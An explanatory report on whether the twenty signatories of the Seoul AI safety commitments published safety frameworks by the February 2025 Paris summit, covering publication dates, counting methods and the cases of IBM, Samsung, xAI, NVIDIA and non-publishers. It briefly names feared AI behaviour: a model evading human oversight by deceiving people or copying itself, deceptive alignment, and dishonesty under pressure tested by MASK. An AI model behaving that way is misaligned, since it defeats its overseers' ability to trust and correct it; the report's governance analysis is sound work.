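# Did the companies that signed the Seoul AI safety commitments deliver by February 2025?

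## What the companies promised in Seoul and how delivery can be tested

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are voluntary promises about how companies will develop and release their most capable AI models. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, that sixteen companies had agreed to them. The UK had hosted an earlier summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and France was due to host the next one in Paris in February 2025. Most of the promises concern conduct inside the companies, which outsiders can hardly observe. But the companies also promised to publish safety frameworks in time for the Paris summit, and anyone can check whether these documents exist. A safety framework explains how a company will assess and manage severe risks from its most capable models.

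The UK government's press release of that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists the sixteen original signatories. Nine are headquartered in the United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, Zhipu.ai of China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

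Four more companies, Magic, Minimax, 01.AI and NVIDIA, joined later. NVIDIA mainly designs the chips on which others train and run AI, Magic is a Californian developer working on code automation, and Minimax and 01.AI are Chinese model developers. The official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has an update note of 7 February 2025 about "additional organisations" but gives no joining dates. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified the four the same day. They had therefore joined by 7 February, three days before the Paris summit opened, but may have agreed weeks earlier. The UK technology ministry did not respond to MLex's requests for comment.

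### What a safety framework contains

*How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues) describes safety frameworks as documents in which developers outline the key risks, how they will measure them and what they will do to reduce them. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) adds governance, meaning who inside the company is responsible for this work and who checks it.

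Suppose a company worries that its chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon. Its framework sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the worry would become serious. Here, the threshold is that the model can guide a person with an undergraduate science degree through producing a known pathogen. The company tests each new model against this threshold, for example by comparing how far novices get with and without the model. If the model falls well short, the company can release it with ordinary safeguards. If it reaches the threshold, the company must first add mitigations, which are measures that lower the risk. It might train the model to refuse such requests, put a filter in front of it, and tighten security around its weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run without any filter. If these measures don't work well enough, a halt condition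 applies, and the company holds back the release or stops developing the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls arrangements of this kind "if-then commitments". The example is close to real ones, such as the threshold in Anthropic's framework for models that significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, collects the wording of this and other published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

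A capability threshold describes what a model can do, while risk also depends on who has access to the model, what they want and how well the safeguards hold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, acknowledges in its brief *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that companies have mostly used capability thresholds as a proxy for risk. A company could instead state a risk tolerance, the maximum probability and severity of harm that it accepts. The Seoul commitments allow either approach.

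### The text and its deadline

AGORA's archived copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has an opening passage, eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes, and a few definitions at the end.

| Paragraph | Outcome | What the company promises |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1. Managing risk | To assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training |
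| II | 1 | To set thresholds of intolerable risk and monitor how close its models come to them |
| III | 1 | To explain how it will choose and apply mitigations that keep risks within the thresholds |
| IV | 1 | To set out what it will do if a model's risks meet or exceed a threshold |
| V | 1 | To keep investing in its ability to do all of the above |
| VI | 2. Accountability | To adhere to I–V, with internal governance, clear roles and sufficient resources |
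| VII | 3. Transparency | To make the implementation of I–VI public, with exceptions |
| VIII | 3 | To explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing its risks, its framework and its adherence |

In the opening passage, the companies promise to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly, and to show that they have done so by publishing a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the summit in France. The framework was therefore meant to be evidence that they had kept their other commitments. Publishing one that covered none of the eight paragraphs would not show that.

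The Paris summit was held on 10 and 11 February 2025, according to the French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit*, and *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus*, a paper from January 2025, treats it as the deadline. The companies agreed to publish "by" the summit, but the press release and the UK government's *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit* (2024) both used "ahead of". Reviewers have settled on the opening day, 10 February, as the due date. The press release applied the promise to companies "where they have not done so already", and *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* counts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as having published by the time it was written, with thirteen companies yet to do so.

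In the same opening passage, the companies affirm current good practices, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), protecting unreleased model weights and helping users recognise AI-generated images and sound. The commitments set no Paris deadline for these practices and require no document on them, and the practices play little part in the later argument about who delivered.

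### The clauses on which delivery turns

Under paragraph II, companies set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Because of that qualification, a company need not declare any capability off limits in itself, but it has to identify the point at which releasing the model without adequate protection would be unacceptable. A capability threshold can therefore count as an intolerable-risk threshold. The closing definition confirms this, since companies may base thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards already in place, the setting in which people use the model, or other relevant factors. The definition ends with a condition: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." A company that promises only to act when risks become "too high" has not met that condition.

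Paragraph II uses "will" for some commitments and "should" for others. Companies *will* set thresholds and assess whether their models have breached them. The thresholds *should* reflect input from trusted actors, including home governments (those of the countries where the companies have their headquarters) "as appropriate". They *should* also align with relevant international agreements and come with an explanation of how the company chose them and specific examples of intolerable situations. The text supports both a strict reviewer who fails a framework for lacking the explanation or the examples and a lenient one who treats them as advice.

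The signatories never defined "severe". The best guide to what the host governments meant is a separate agreement made the next day, in which 27 nations and the European Union agreed to develop their own shared risk thresholds. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives that agreement's examples of severe risks: a model that meaningfully helps non-state actors to acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and a model that evades human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself. The agreement bound only governments, so a company could draw up a different list of severe risks without breaking its commitments.

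Paragraph IV is the most demanding promise in the document. A company must describe the explicit processes it will follow if a model's risks meet or exceed a threshold, and it may continue developing and deploying the model only if it assesses that the remaining risks would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep the risks below the thresholds, and each company judges for itself whether that condition is met.

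This paragraph also fits poorly with the way companies write thresholds. Mitigations can bring a risk back below a threshold, but they usually leave the model's underlying ability unchanged. A filter may block instructions for making a pathogen, for example, while the model remains able to produce them. If a company's only threshold is a capability, then keeping risks "below the thresholds" has no literal meaning, and someone has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. The Frontier Model Forum handles this with a separate rule for each kind of threshold. A company above a capability threshold should act if it lacks effective safeguards for that level of ability, and a company above a risk threshold should act if its safeguards do not bring the risk down. The Forum calls this a "key requirement" of the Seoul commitments, although its own wording is softer than theirs. It asks for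 "appropriate action such as restricting further development and public deployment" until safeguards exist, which seems to let a company keep using the model internally.

Paragraph VII commits the companies to public transparency, with two exceptions. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* pointed out this limit when the companies signed. Each company judges for itself whether an exception applies, but it should still share the withheld details with trusted actors such as its home government. If a published framework has only vague thresholds, an outside reviewer cannot tell whether the company showed precise ones to a ministry or never wrote any. The exceptions limit what a framework must disclose, but it is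 hard to read them as permission to publish no framework at all.

The companies also said that their approaches "may evolve" because the science was new, and promised to tell the public about any changes and the reasons for them. A company that loosens a threshold and publicly explains why has kept this part of the promise, whatever the merits of the new threshold, but a company that silently drops a threshold has broken it.

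### What the signatories and governments left open

The eight paragraphs of the commitments contain no reviewer, reporting procedure or penalty, and under paragraph VIII a company need only explain how outsiders take part "if at all". In a written answer of 15 January 2025, in the records of the UK Parliament (2025), the government said that the commitments were voluntary and that it intended to introduce binding requirements. A member of parliament later asked for the government's assessment of Google's compliance in relation to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The minister Feryal Clark gave no assessment in her reply of 7 July 2025, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), but said that the government expects all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that its AI Security Institute has ongoing discussions with the major developers. She gave nearly the same answer when asked that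 week what the government was doing to make the companies honour their promises, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records. Judging compliance was therefore left to non-profits, academics and journalists, each with their own reading of the text. In the May 2024 press release, Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, had already expressed the hope that the commitments would help the public to judge individual companies.

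It is unclear whether a draft counts. The companies promised to publish "a safety framework", with no mention of a final version or board approval. In the months before Paris, the UK institute invited signatories to bring "current or draft" frameworks to a closed conference in San Francisco, according to the AI Security Institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024). This suggests that the organisers saw drafts as a step towards the promised framework. But every framework is provisional to some degree, given the clause on evolving approaches, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, lists one that xAI had marked as a draft among the published policies. The answer probably depends on what the draft commits the company to now, because paragraph IV calls for processes that a company intends to follow, and a draft about what it might adopt later does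 not contain any.

Read literally, the official text gives the four late joiners the same deadline as the original sixteen companies, because their names now appear above the same sentence. But a company that joined in the first week of February would have had only days to do what the others had nearly nine months for. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged only the original sixteen. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all twenty and treats any signatory without a framework as having failed to honour its commitment. Neither choice is wrong, but readers need to know whether the total is sixteen or twenty to interpret a figure such as "eight companies failed".

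The better reading of the commitments is that every signatory had to publish a framework, even without a frontier model, though a company far behind the frontier could reasonably publish a short one. A signatory with a modest model could argue that it had nothing to assess and therefore nothing to publish, because the text covers only frontier AI. The signatories defined that as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", a standard few companies meet at any one time. The argument is weak because the commitment to publish applies to every listed organisation, whatever models it has, and according to the press release the companies "will each publish" a framework. A framework is also a plan that a company can, and ideally does, write before it has a dangerous model. In its call for conference papers, the UK institute asked what help companies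 might need if they were "yet to produce a frontier AI system and/or a safety framework", which suggests that it expected frameworks from them too.

### Five tests

The text of the commitments supports five tests of delivery. These tests check whether a framework contains the promised elements, so a poor framework can pass all five.

1. Published: the company has released a document, under whatever title, that sets out its own approach. A statement of intent does not pass, and neither does a text that only a government has seen.
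2. On time: the document was public by 10 February 2025. Publication before the Seoul summit counts.
3. About severe risks: the document deals with large-scale harm from the company's most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. General principles on fairness or privacy do not pass, however good they are.
4. With thresholds: the company states a level at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, in terms that let someone determine whether a model has reached it. A capability threshold can pass. On a strict reading the company must also explain its choice and give examples.
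5. With a halt condition: the company names a circumstance in which it will stop developing or deploying a model. METR records stopping deployment and stopping development separately, and some companies promise only one of them. Since the Seoul wording is "develop or deploy", a strict reviewer will want both.

Reviewers can apply the first two tests with little more than a web page and a date, so they should reach almost the same number once they agree on whether drafts count and how many companies to include in the total. The other three tests require reading and judgement. Most of the published disagreement about whether the companies delivered comes from how many of the five tests a reviewer applied, and how strictly.

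## Which companies had published a safety framework by 10 February 2025

Eleven of the twenty signatories had published a safety framework by the deadline, counting a draft from xAI whose timing is uncertain. Ten were among the original sixteen, and the other, Magic, joined later. This count comes from an early version of METR's list of published policies, which accounts for every signatory. Eleven had a framework, seven had nothing, and METR describes the documents from IBM and Samsung separately.

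The table shows what each of the eleven companies published and when. Only some companies dated the announcement or the document. For the rest, the date is inferred, and the fourth column gives the basis.

| Company | Safety framework | First publication | Basis for the date | Original signatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | Company announcement | Yes |
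| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (Beta) | 18 December 2023 | Date on the document | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | Company announcement | Yes, as Google |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | By 6 July 2024 | Newsletter report | No |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | Between the Seoul summit and early February 2025 | Order of METR's list | Yes |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Probably by 6 February 2025 | Order of METR's list | Yes |
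| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | About 6 February 2025 | Time stamp in the link | Yes |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | File name | Yes |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Probably 6 to 10 February 2025 | Order of METR's list | Yes |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Probably 9 or 10 February 2025 | File name | Yes |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (Draft) | By 20 February 2025, possibly earlier | File name | Yes |

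### How firm the dates are

Three of the dates come from the companies themselves. Anthropic (2023) announced its policy on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) is dated 18 December. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) presented the framework of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on 17 May 2024, four days before the announcement in Seoul. Magic's policy was public by 6 July 2024, when Clark (2024) discussed it in his newsletter, *Import AI 378*. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* also dates it to July.

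The evidence for the other companies is less direct. In March 2025 METR published a comparison of the frameworks with links to the companies' files, and some of these links contain dates. The last ten digits of the number in G42's link, read as a Unix time stamp (seconds since the start of 1970), give the morning of 6 February 2025. Cohere's file name includes "february-2025". Amazon's includes "2-7-final-2-9", which seems to mean that the text was finished on 7 February and revised on the 9th, the day before the summit opened.

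The best guide to when Naver, Meta and Microsoft published is the order of METR's list, which matches the order of publication wherever there is other evidence of a date. Microsoft comes between Cohere and Amazon, which suggests it published in the last few days before the summit. Meta comes just before G42, so it probably published by 6 February. Naver comes between Magic and Meta. *A Grading Rubric* counted four published frameworks in September 2024, not including Naver's. Either Naver published later, or the researchers missed its document or did not consider it a safety framework.

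Time stamps and file names are weaker evidence of a publication date than a dated announcement. A time stamp shows when someone uploaded a file, which may be a corrected copy, and a file name shows at most when someone saved it. Amazon could in principle have finished its text on 9 February and posted it two days later.

The evidence on timing is weakest for xAI. The copy of its draft that METR linked in March has 20 February in its file name, ten days after the deadline. xAI may well have posted an earlier version in time and later replaced it, but the file name isn't enough to confirm this. The total of eleven therefore includes four companies with firm dates, six with indirect but consistent evidence, and xAI, which is counted on the assumption that it published in time.

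### How one list produces several counts

Eleven of the twenty signatories (55 per cent) had published a framework by 10 February 2025. Among the original sixteen, which did not include Magic, ten had (about 63 per cent). Excluding xAI's document, because it was a draft or because of its date, lowers the counts to ten of twenty and nine of sixteen.

The figures also change with the date, as the next table shows. The table uses METR's classification throughout, so it includes xAI's draft and excludes the documents from IBM and Samsung.

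| Date | Original sixteen | All twenty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2024, Seoul announcement | 3 | Not applicable, as only sixteen had signed | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published |
| 10 February 2025, the deadline | 10 | 11 | Seven more original signatories, plus Magic |
| March 2025 | 10 | 12 | NVIDIA |
| December 2025 | 10 | 12 | None |

NVIDIA is the twelfth company. METR's early list has it among the signatories without a framework, but the March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes its Frontier AI Risk Assessment. These editions show roughly when METR added the document, though NVIDIA could have posted it somewhat earlier. NVIDIA joined after the original sixteen signatories, so the list doesn't support a count of twelve out of sixteen. METR's December 2025 edition names the same twelve companies.

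The figure of eight companies in default comes from *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, a paper that first appeared in November 2025 and was revised for a conference in 2026. It is the twenty signatories minus the twelve that had published a framework. The count can be checked by name against a later version of METR's list. Six companies had published nothing (01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai), and IBM and Samsung bring the total to eight.

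The paper's eight signatories without a framework, out of twenty, include the three Chinese ones. It mentions those three first and then says that eight have "likewise" failed to publish, which could be read as eleven in total, but its count of twelve publishers confirms that the total is eight. That figure describes the situation in late 2025. On 10 February, nine signatories, including NVIDIA, still had no framework on METR's list, and six of the nine belonged to the original sixteen.

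The paper counts IBM and Samsung among the eight defaulters, but METR, in a footnote to its March 2025 edition, mentions them as companies that published "similar documents" in response to the Seoul commitments. Accepting both documents would reduce the number of defaulters to six. The paper's number matches METR's list so closely that it is better to treat it as a stricter reading of the same record than as an independent count.

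Three of the original sixteen companies had published a framework before they signed, so the promise required something new from only thirteen. Seven of those thirteen (54 per cent) had published by the deadline: Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and, with the reservation above, xAI. This is a more useful measure of what the promise achieved than the headline figure of ten of sixteen, which includes the three companies that had already published.

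### What a count of documents leaves out

A count of published frameworks gives every document the same weight. Anthropic's board had formally approved its policy before publication and had to approve any changes. xAI's document is counted too, although the company labelled it a draft.

A company could publish a framework before putting it fully into practice. Google DeepMind called its first version exploratory and aimed to implement it fully by early 2025. In July 2024, Magic still had to develop detailed tests for dangerous capabilities, which it committed to do before deploying coding models at the frontier. Both companies nevertheless published their frameworks well before the deadline, so they pass the first test of delivery.

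In its March 2025 comparison, METR notes that Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise risks in particular fields of use, while other companies concentrate on catastrophic harm. Cohere's document is mainly about risks to its business customers. Reviewers who apply the test for severe risks strictly could therefore count fewer companies than METR, even if they agree on the publication dates.

METR also has a stake in the subject. It introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic thanked METR, then called ARC Evals, for helping to develop the first one. According to Clark, METR also advised Magic. This makes METR well placed to keep the record, but its view of what belongs on the list probably reflects the kind of document it had promoted. Another compiler might have included IBM's summary of its existing governance practices. METR adds that listing a document does not mean endorsing its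 contents.

### When the frameworks appeared

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks before the Seoul commitments, so the commitments cannot have caused them. The frameworks' origins include METR's proposal and pressure from governments. OpenAI presented its framework as part of meeting the voluntary commitments it had made in July 2023, and Anthropic related its policy to its recent commitments to the White House. Google DeepMind described its framework as following the approach of "Responsible Capability Scaling". *A Grading Rubric* notes that the UK technology department had proposed seven practices for such policies, and that researchers reviewed company statements on safety frameworks before the Bletchley summit of 2023.

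These early frameworks probably influenced the Seoul text, rather than the reverse. By December 2023 OpenAI had a rule that it would deploy only models whose risk, after mitigation, was "medium" or lower, and would continue developing only those at "high" or lower. Anthropic's policy implied a pause in training if the company's models outgrew its safety procedures. The halt condition in paragraph IV of the commitments has the same structure. In August 2024 METR described the three existing policies as expanding on the high-level objectives of the commitments, although the policies came first. The commitments could still spread this existing practice to companies that had not adopted it.

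Few other companies published a framework in the following months. Magic did so within seven weeks of the summit, but it had not yet signed the commitments and was under no obligation to publish. It had advice from METR and could use the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI as models, since Clark compares Magic's policy to theirs. When Magic later signed the commitments, it had already done what they required. In METR's order, Naver is the only original signatory clearly separate from the February rush, and its publication date is one of the less certain ones.

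G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon then appear to have published their frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, and Meta and xAI may have done so too. METR lists eight frameworks from the 265 days between the Seoul announcement and the deadline. If they had appeared at random times, one would expect about 0.3 of them in the last ten days, far fewer than even the cautious count of four.

Companies that already had a framework also published updates that week. Google DeepMind (2025) issued version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 4 February, adding levels for deceptive alignment, the risk that a model only appears to share its developers' aims. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), published on 7 February, reported progress on the company's promises from Bletchley and Seoul. OpenAI pointed to its 2023 framework and said it planned to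 publish a revised version, with refined risk thresholds and mitigations, later in the year, after the Paris summit.

### What the timing shows about cause

The bunching of publication dates is good evidence that the Paris summit determined when companies published. It is harder to establish whether they would have written the frameworks without the promise, and there are at least four other explanations to consider for why they did.

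Publicity is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Companies like to have something to announce when ministers and journalists are gathering, whether or not they have promised anything. Google DeepMind published its first framework in the week before the Seoul summit, when no public deadline existed, and its second version in the week before the Paris summit, long after it had met the requirement. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also launched a tool just before Paris, on 7 February, through which AI developers can report on their safety practices, as MLex reported. Several signatories supported it. Because the Seoul text set the Paris summit as the deadline, the dates alone cannot establish whether companies published for the publicity or to keep their promise.

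Imitation is a weaker alternative explanation. Anthropic had hoped in 2023 that its policy would start a "race to the top" if others adopted it as a standard, and OpenAI encouraged the rest of the industry to take similar steps. More companies might have followed in any case. But imitation should lead companies to publish gradually, as they did between September 2023 and July 2024, and would not by itself explain why four or more documents appeared in the same ten days.

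Companies may also have been preparing for regulation, including the binding requirements that the UK government planned. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes how, later in 2025, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Senate Bill 53 both called for published or formal safety frameworks. Expecting such rules could explain why companies had started drafting early, but not why they released their frameworks that week, months before either measure was in place.

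The promise may also have delayed some publications. A company with a finished framework in November had little reason to release it before its competitors did, and some reason to wait and see what they wrote. Magic, Anthropic and OpenAI had all published without needing a deadline. Some of the February frameworks may have been ready earlier, so waiting may explain part of the bunching. But the name of Amazon's file suggests that the company was still revising its text on the eve of the summit.

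Signatories cannot be fairly compared with companies that never signed, because companies already inclined to publish were probably more willing to sign. Magic, for example, published its framework before signing. So although all twelve publishers in METR's December 2025 edition are signatories, this does not show that signing led them to publish. A promise with a deadline was evidently not enough on its own, since none of the three Chinese signatories published a framework. Zhipu.ai had made the same promise as Meta and Microsoft and had the same nine months to meet it, while Minimax and 01.AI joined later. Competitors, domestic politics or customers' expectations must have mattered too, but the dates do not show how much.

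The Seoul commitments probably led to some, and at most all, of the seven new frameworks from original signatories. A company can make news at a summit without writing a framework for severe risks, a specialised kind of document that only three of the sixteen had produced before Seoul, so publicity may explain the timing of an announcement better than the decision to write a framework. The commitments also seem to have influenced IBM and Samsung, because METR describes their documents as responses to the commitments, even though it would not count them as safety frameworks.

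Events after the Paris summit support the same conclusion. NVIDIA was the only addition to METR's list by March 2025, and in December 2025 the same eight signatories still had no framework on it. If companies had been publishing because they were imitating each other or expected regulation, more should have followed. However, California's law gave smaller signatories little reason to hurry, because it applies only to large frontier developers and did not take effect until January 2026. The Seoul text set no second deadline for companies that had missed the first.

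## Companies that published nothing, a draft or a different kind of document

Ten of the twenty signatories had no finished safety framework on METR's list at the deadline. IBM and Samsung published documents on other subjects, xAI had a draft, and NVIDIA published its framework some weeks late. METR listed no document for the other six: Mistral AI, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai, Minimax and 01.AI.

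### IBM and Samsung

IBM responded to the Seoul commitments on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, with *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025), a blog post about how the company already governs its AI. The post describes IBM's ethics principles, a programme for tracking data and models, and a guide to the responsible use of Granite, IBM's family of language models. The guide, which IBM published in October 2024, covers data preparation, training, evaluation and continuous feedback. Much of the rest of the post lists industry alliances and open-source projects that IBM supports.

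The post does not cover biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of control. IBM names no level of risk it would find intolerable and no circumstance in which it would hold back a model. METR says it left IBM off its list because the company summarised its existing practices "without publishing a safety framework for managing severe AI risks". IBM itself claims only that its governance "aligns with the Seoul commitments' core objectives", not that it has published the promised framework. A generous reviewer could pass IBM on publication and timing, but not on severe risks, thresholds or a halt condition.

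Samsung's five-page *AI Safety Framework* is about AI built into consumer electronics. Samsung describes how it checks the quality and privacy of its data, keeps records on each model and tests models for safety. The tests use public benchmarks for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and general reliability, and a red team attacks the model in an isolated environment. If testers find a weakness, the developers may retrain the model or choose a safer one to deploy. This is the closest the document comes to a halt condition, but Samsung does not state what result would require the developers to do either. Toxic or biased output from a household device is also not the large-scale harm that the Seoul text is about.

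METR doesn't explicitly say why it excluded Samsung. It calls Samsung's document an "on-device" framework and mentions it right after IBM's summary, so the reason is probably the same as for IBM.

On its *AI Ethics* web page, last updated in June 2026, Samsung reports that it fulfilled its commitments under a different agreement, the "Seoul AI Business Pledge", including by announcing its AI Safety Framework. The Korea Times (2024) distinguished that pledge from the Seoul commitments but described the two as aligned. Samsung may well have kept the business pledge, but its page does not mention the Seoul commitments, which it also signed and which called for thresholds and a halt condition.

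METR excluded these two documents more for their purpose than for how little they contain. The list includes documents from Cohere and NVIDIA, although METR's March 2025 comparison found only three of nine common elements in each, and neither had a capability threshold or a halt condition. The Seoul text supports judging by purpose, since the companies committed to a framework "focused on severe risks". Cohere's document is hard to include on that basis because it is mainly about risks to business customers. A reviewer who accepts it needs to explain why Samsung's document on risks to consumers is different.

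### xAI's draft and its missed date

xAI probably did publish its draft on the last possible day. METR linked a copy with 20 February in its file name, but another copy on xAI's website has 10 February 2025 in its name. xAI's next deadline points to the same date. The company promised an updated version "within three months", and The Midas Project took this to mean 10 May, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. (Çelebi places the draft's release at the Seoul summit, evidently confusing it with Paris.) The count of eleven published frameworks at the deadline is therefore safer than METR's link alone would suggest.

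In its eight-page draft, xAI (2025) expected the framework to apply only to "future models not currently in development". This would exclude the version of Grok already in use and any model then in training. xAI focused on requests that could realistically help someone use weapons of mass destruction, or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, to kill more than a hundred people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

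For each test of dangerous knowledge or skill, xAI wrote a placeholder threshold of "X%", followed by an example, and left the real numbers to a later version.

| Test | What it measures | Example threshold | Reference score in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical laboratory skills in virology | 15% | 22.1% for expert virologists, 35.4% for the best language models |
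| WMDP-Bio | Hazardous knowledge of biology | 65% | 82.2% for GPT-4 |
| ProtocolQA | Repairing faulty laboratory protocols | 50% | 79% for human experts |
| BioLP-bench | Finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol | 20% | 38.4% for the average expert |
| Cybench | Professional-level hacking challenges | 30% | 35% for the leading model |
| WMDP-Cyber | Hazardous knowledge of cybersecurity | 50% | 55.3% for GPT-4 |

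Every example threshold is lower than its reference score, and on four of the six tests existing models had already exceeded the threshold. Such low thresholds make more sense if xAI planned to test Grok with its safeguards in place, so that a low score would show the model refusing to help, than if xAI meant to measure what the model knows. The draft supports this reading, since it treats safeguards as adequate only if Grok's scores stay within the thresholds. But the same passage leaves room for exceptions where the expected benefits of a release outweigh the risks on a particular test.

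xAI missed its own date of 10 May. It then released a new model, Grok 4, without any safety reports, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, a *Fortune* article of 17 July. The draft was still xAI's only framework at that point. It would have covered Grok 4 only if xAI had not yet begun developing that model in February.

xAI's first version without the word "draft" is dated 20 August 2025, 102 days after the company's own deadline and more than six months after the Paris summit. In it, xAI (2025) dropped the restriction to future models and set two conditions for deployment. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

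The August text is weaker than the draft in other respects. It keeps most of the tests in the table but no longer gives even an example of a threshold for them. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls the loss of thresholds the biggest difference between the two versions. This is fair to say of the tests of dangerous capabilities but too harsh on the framework as a whole, because the draft's numbers were only examples and the two new ones are actual conditions. xAI also softened its emergency plan from saying it *would* temporarily shut down a system to saying it *may*, if keeping the system running materially and unjustifiably raised the likelihood of a catastrophe.

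xAI therefore met the deadline only if a draft counts. If a framework has to apply to the models a company is actually building, xAI first published one in August 2025.

### NVIDIA's late assessment

NVIDIA is the only signatory that missed the deadline and was later added to METR's list. METR's March 2025 comparison includes NVIDIA's document, so the company was probably no more than seven weeks late. It also joined the commitments late, so it may have had little time to prepare.

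*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), written by four NVIDIA employees, says that NVIDIA has no frontier models under development but could apply its existing risk assessment method to its advanced models. One copy carries the line "Applicable from August 2025", so NVIDIA has probably revised the text since March.

The method has two steps. NVIDIA first puts each product in one of five categories, according to its intended use, its capabilities and how autonomously it operates. A frontier model belongs in the highest category, where an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee, has to approve a detailed assessment. In that assessment, engineers give each hazard a score from 1 to 64:

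risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency ranges from 1 to 4, and each of the other four terms from 0.5 to 2. A hazard scores higher on detectability if it is hard to notice, and higher on predictability if it occurs at random. The engineers then choose safeguards and estimate the remaining risk. In NVIDIA's example, blocking toxic prompts, limiting the rate of use and watermarking the output reduce the risk score for disinformation from 49 to 5. The example can only be a rough illustration, because no combination of the listed values gives 49.

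This formula suits product safety better than severe risks. Its two severity terms measure how long a harm lasts and how quickly it arrives, but not how many people it affects. A very unlikely catastrophe that is permanent, instantaneous, random and hidden until it happens scores 16 (1 × 4 × 4), the same as a frequent but intermittent fault with middling values on the other terms (4 × 2 × 2). NVIDIA partly makes up for this by promising to test frontier models against extreme but plausible scenarios, and it lists cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among the possible hazards.

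### The six without a framework

Minimax and 01.AI joined late, so they had a better excuse in February 2025 than Mistral AI, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. That excuse no longer held by the end of the year. In December, METR still counted none of the six among the companies that had published, whereas NVIDIA, which also joined late, had published within weeks.

METR records which companies published a framework but does not say why the others did not. Nationality seems to explain only part of the pattern. In the United Arab Emirates, G42 published a framework but the Technology Innovation Institute did not. In South Korea, Naver published one, while Samsung's document was about consumer devices. Most of the American signatories published, but Inflection AI did not. China was the only country where several companies signed and none published.

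The Chinese industry has its own AI Safety Commitments, dated December 2024. METR's resources page includes an article from Carnegie, a think tank, on how these commitments mirror the Seoul ones. A company that agreed to both would still need to publish a framework to meet the Seoul commitments, which call for each company to publish its own thresholds, mitigations and plan for what to do when a model is too dangerous.

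Some of the six are still releasing models. Zhipu.ai, for example, released GLM-5.2 with unrestricted open weights on 16 June 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. Anyone can download such a model and run it without the developer's filters, and the developer cannot take back the copies. The developer therefore has to decide before release whether the model is safe enough, and a safety framework is meant to guide that decision.

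### The defence that a company has no frontier model

The best defence for these companies is that they had no frontier model. The commitments cover only frontier AI, so a company with a modest model could reasonably say that the duties to test it and monitor its risks did not yet apply.

The duty to publish is harder to avoid, and other signatories met it without a frontier model. NVIDIA published a framework while stating that it was not developing frontier models. xAI's draft covered only models that it had not yet begun to develop.

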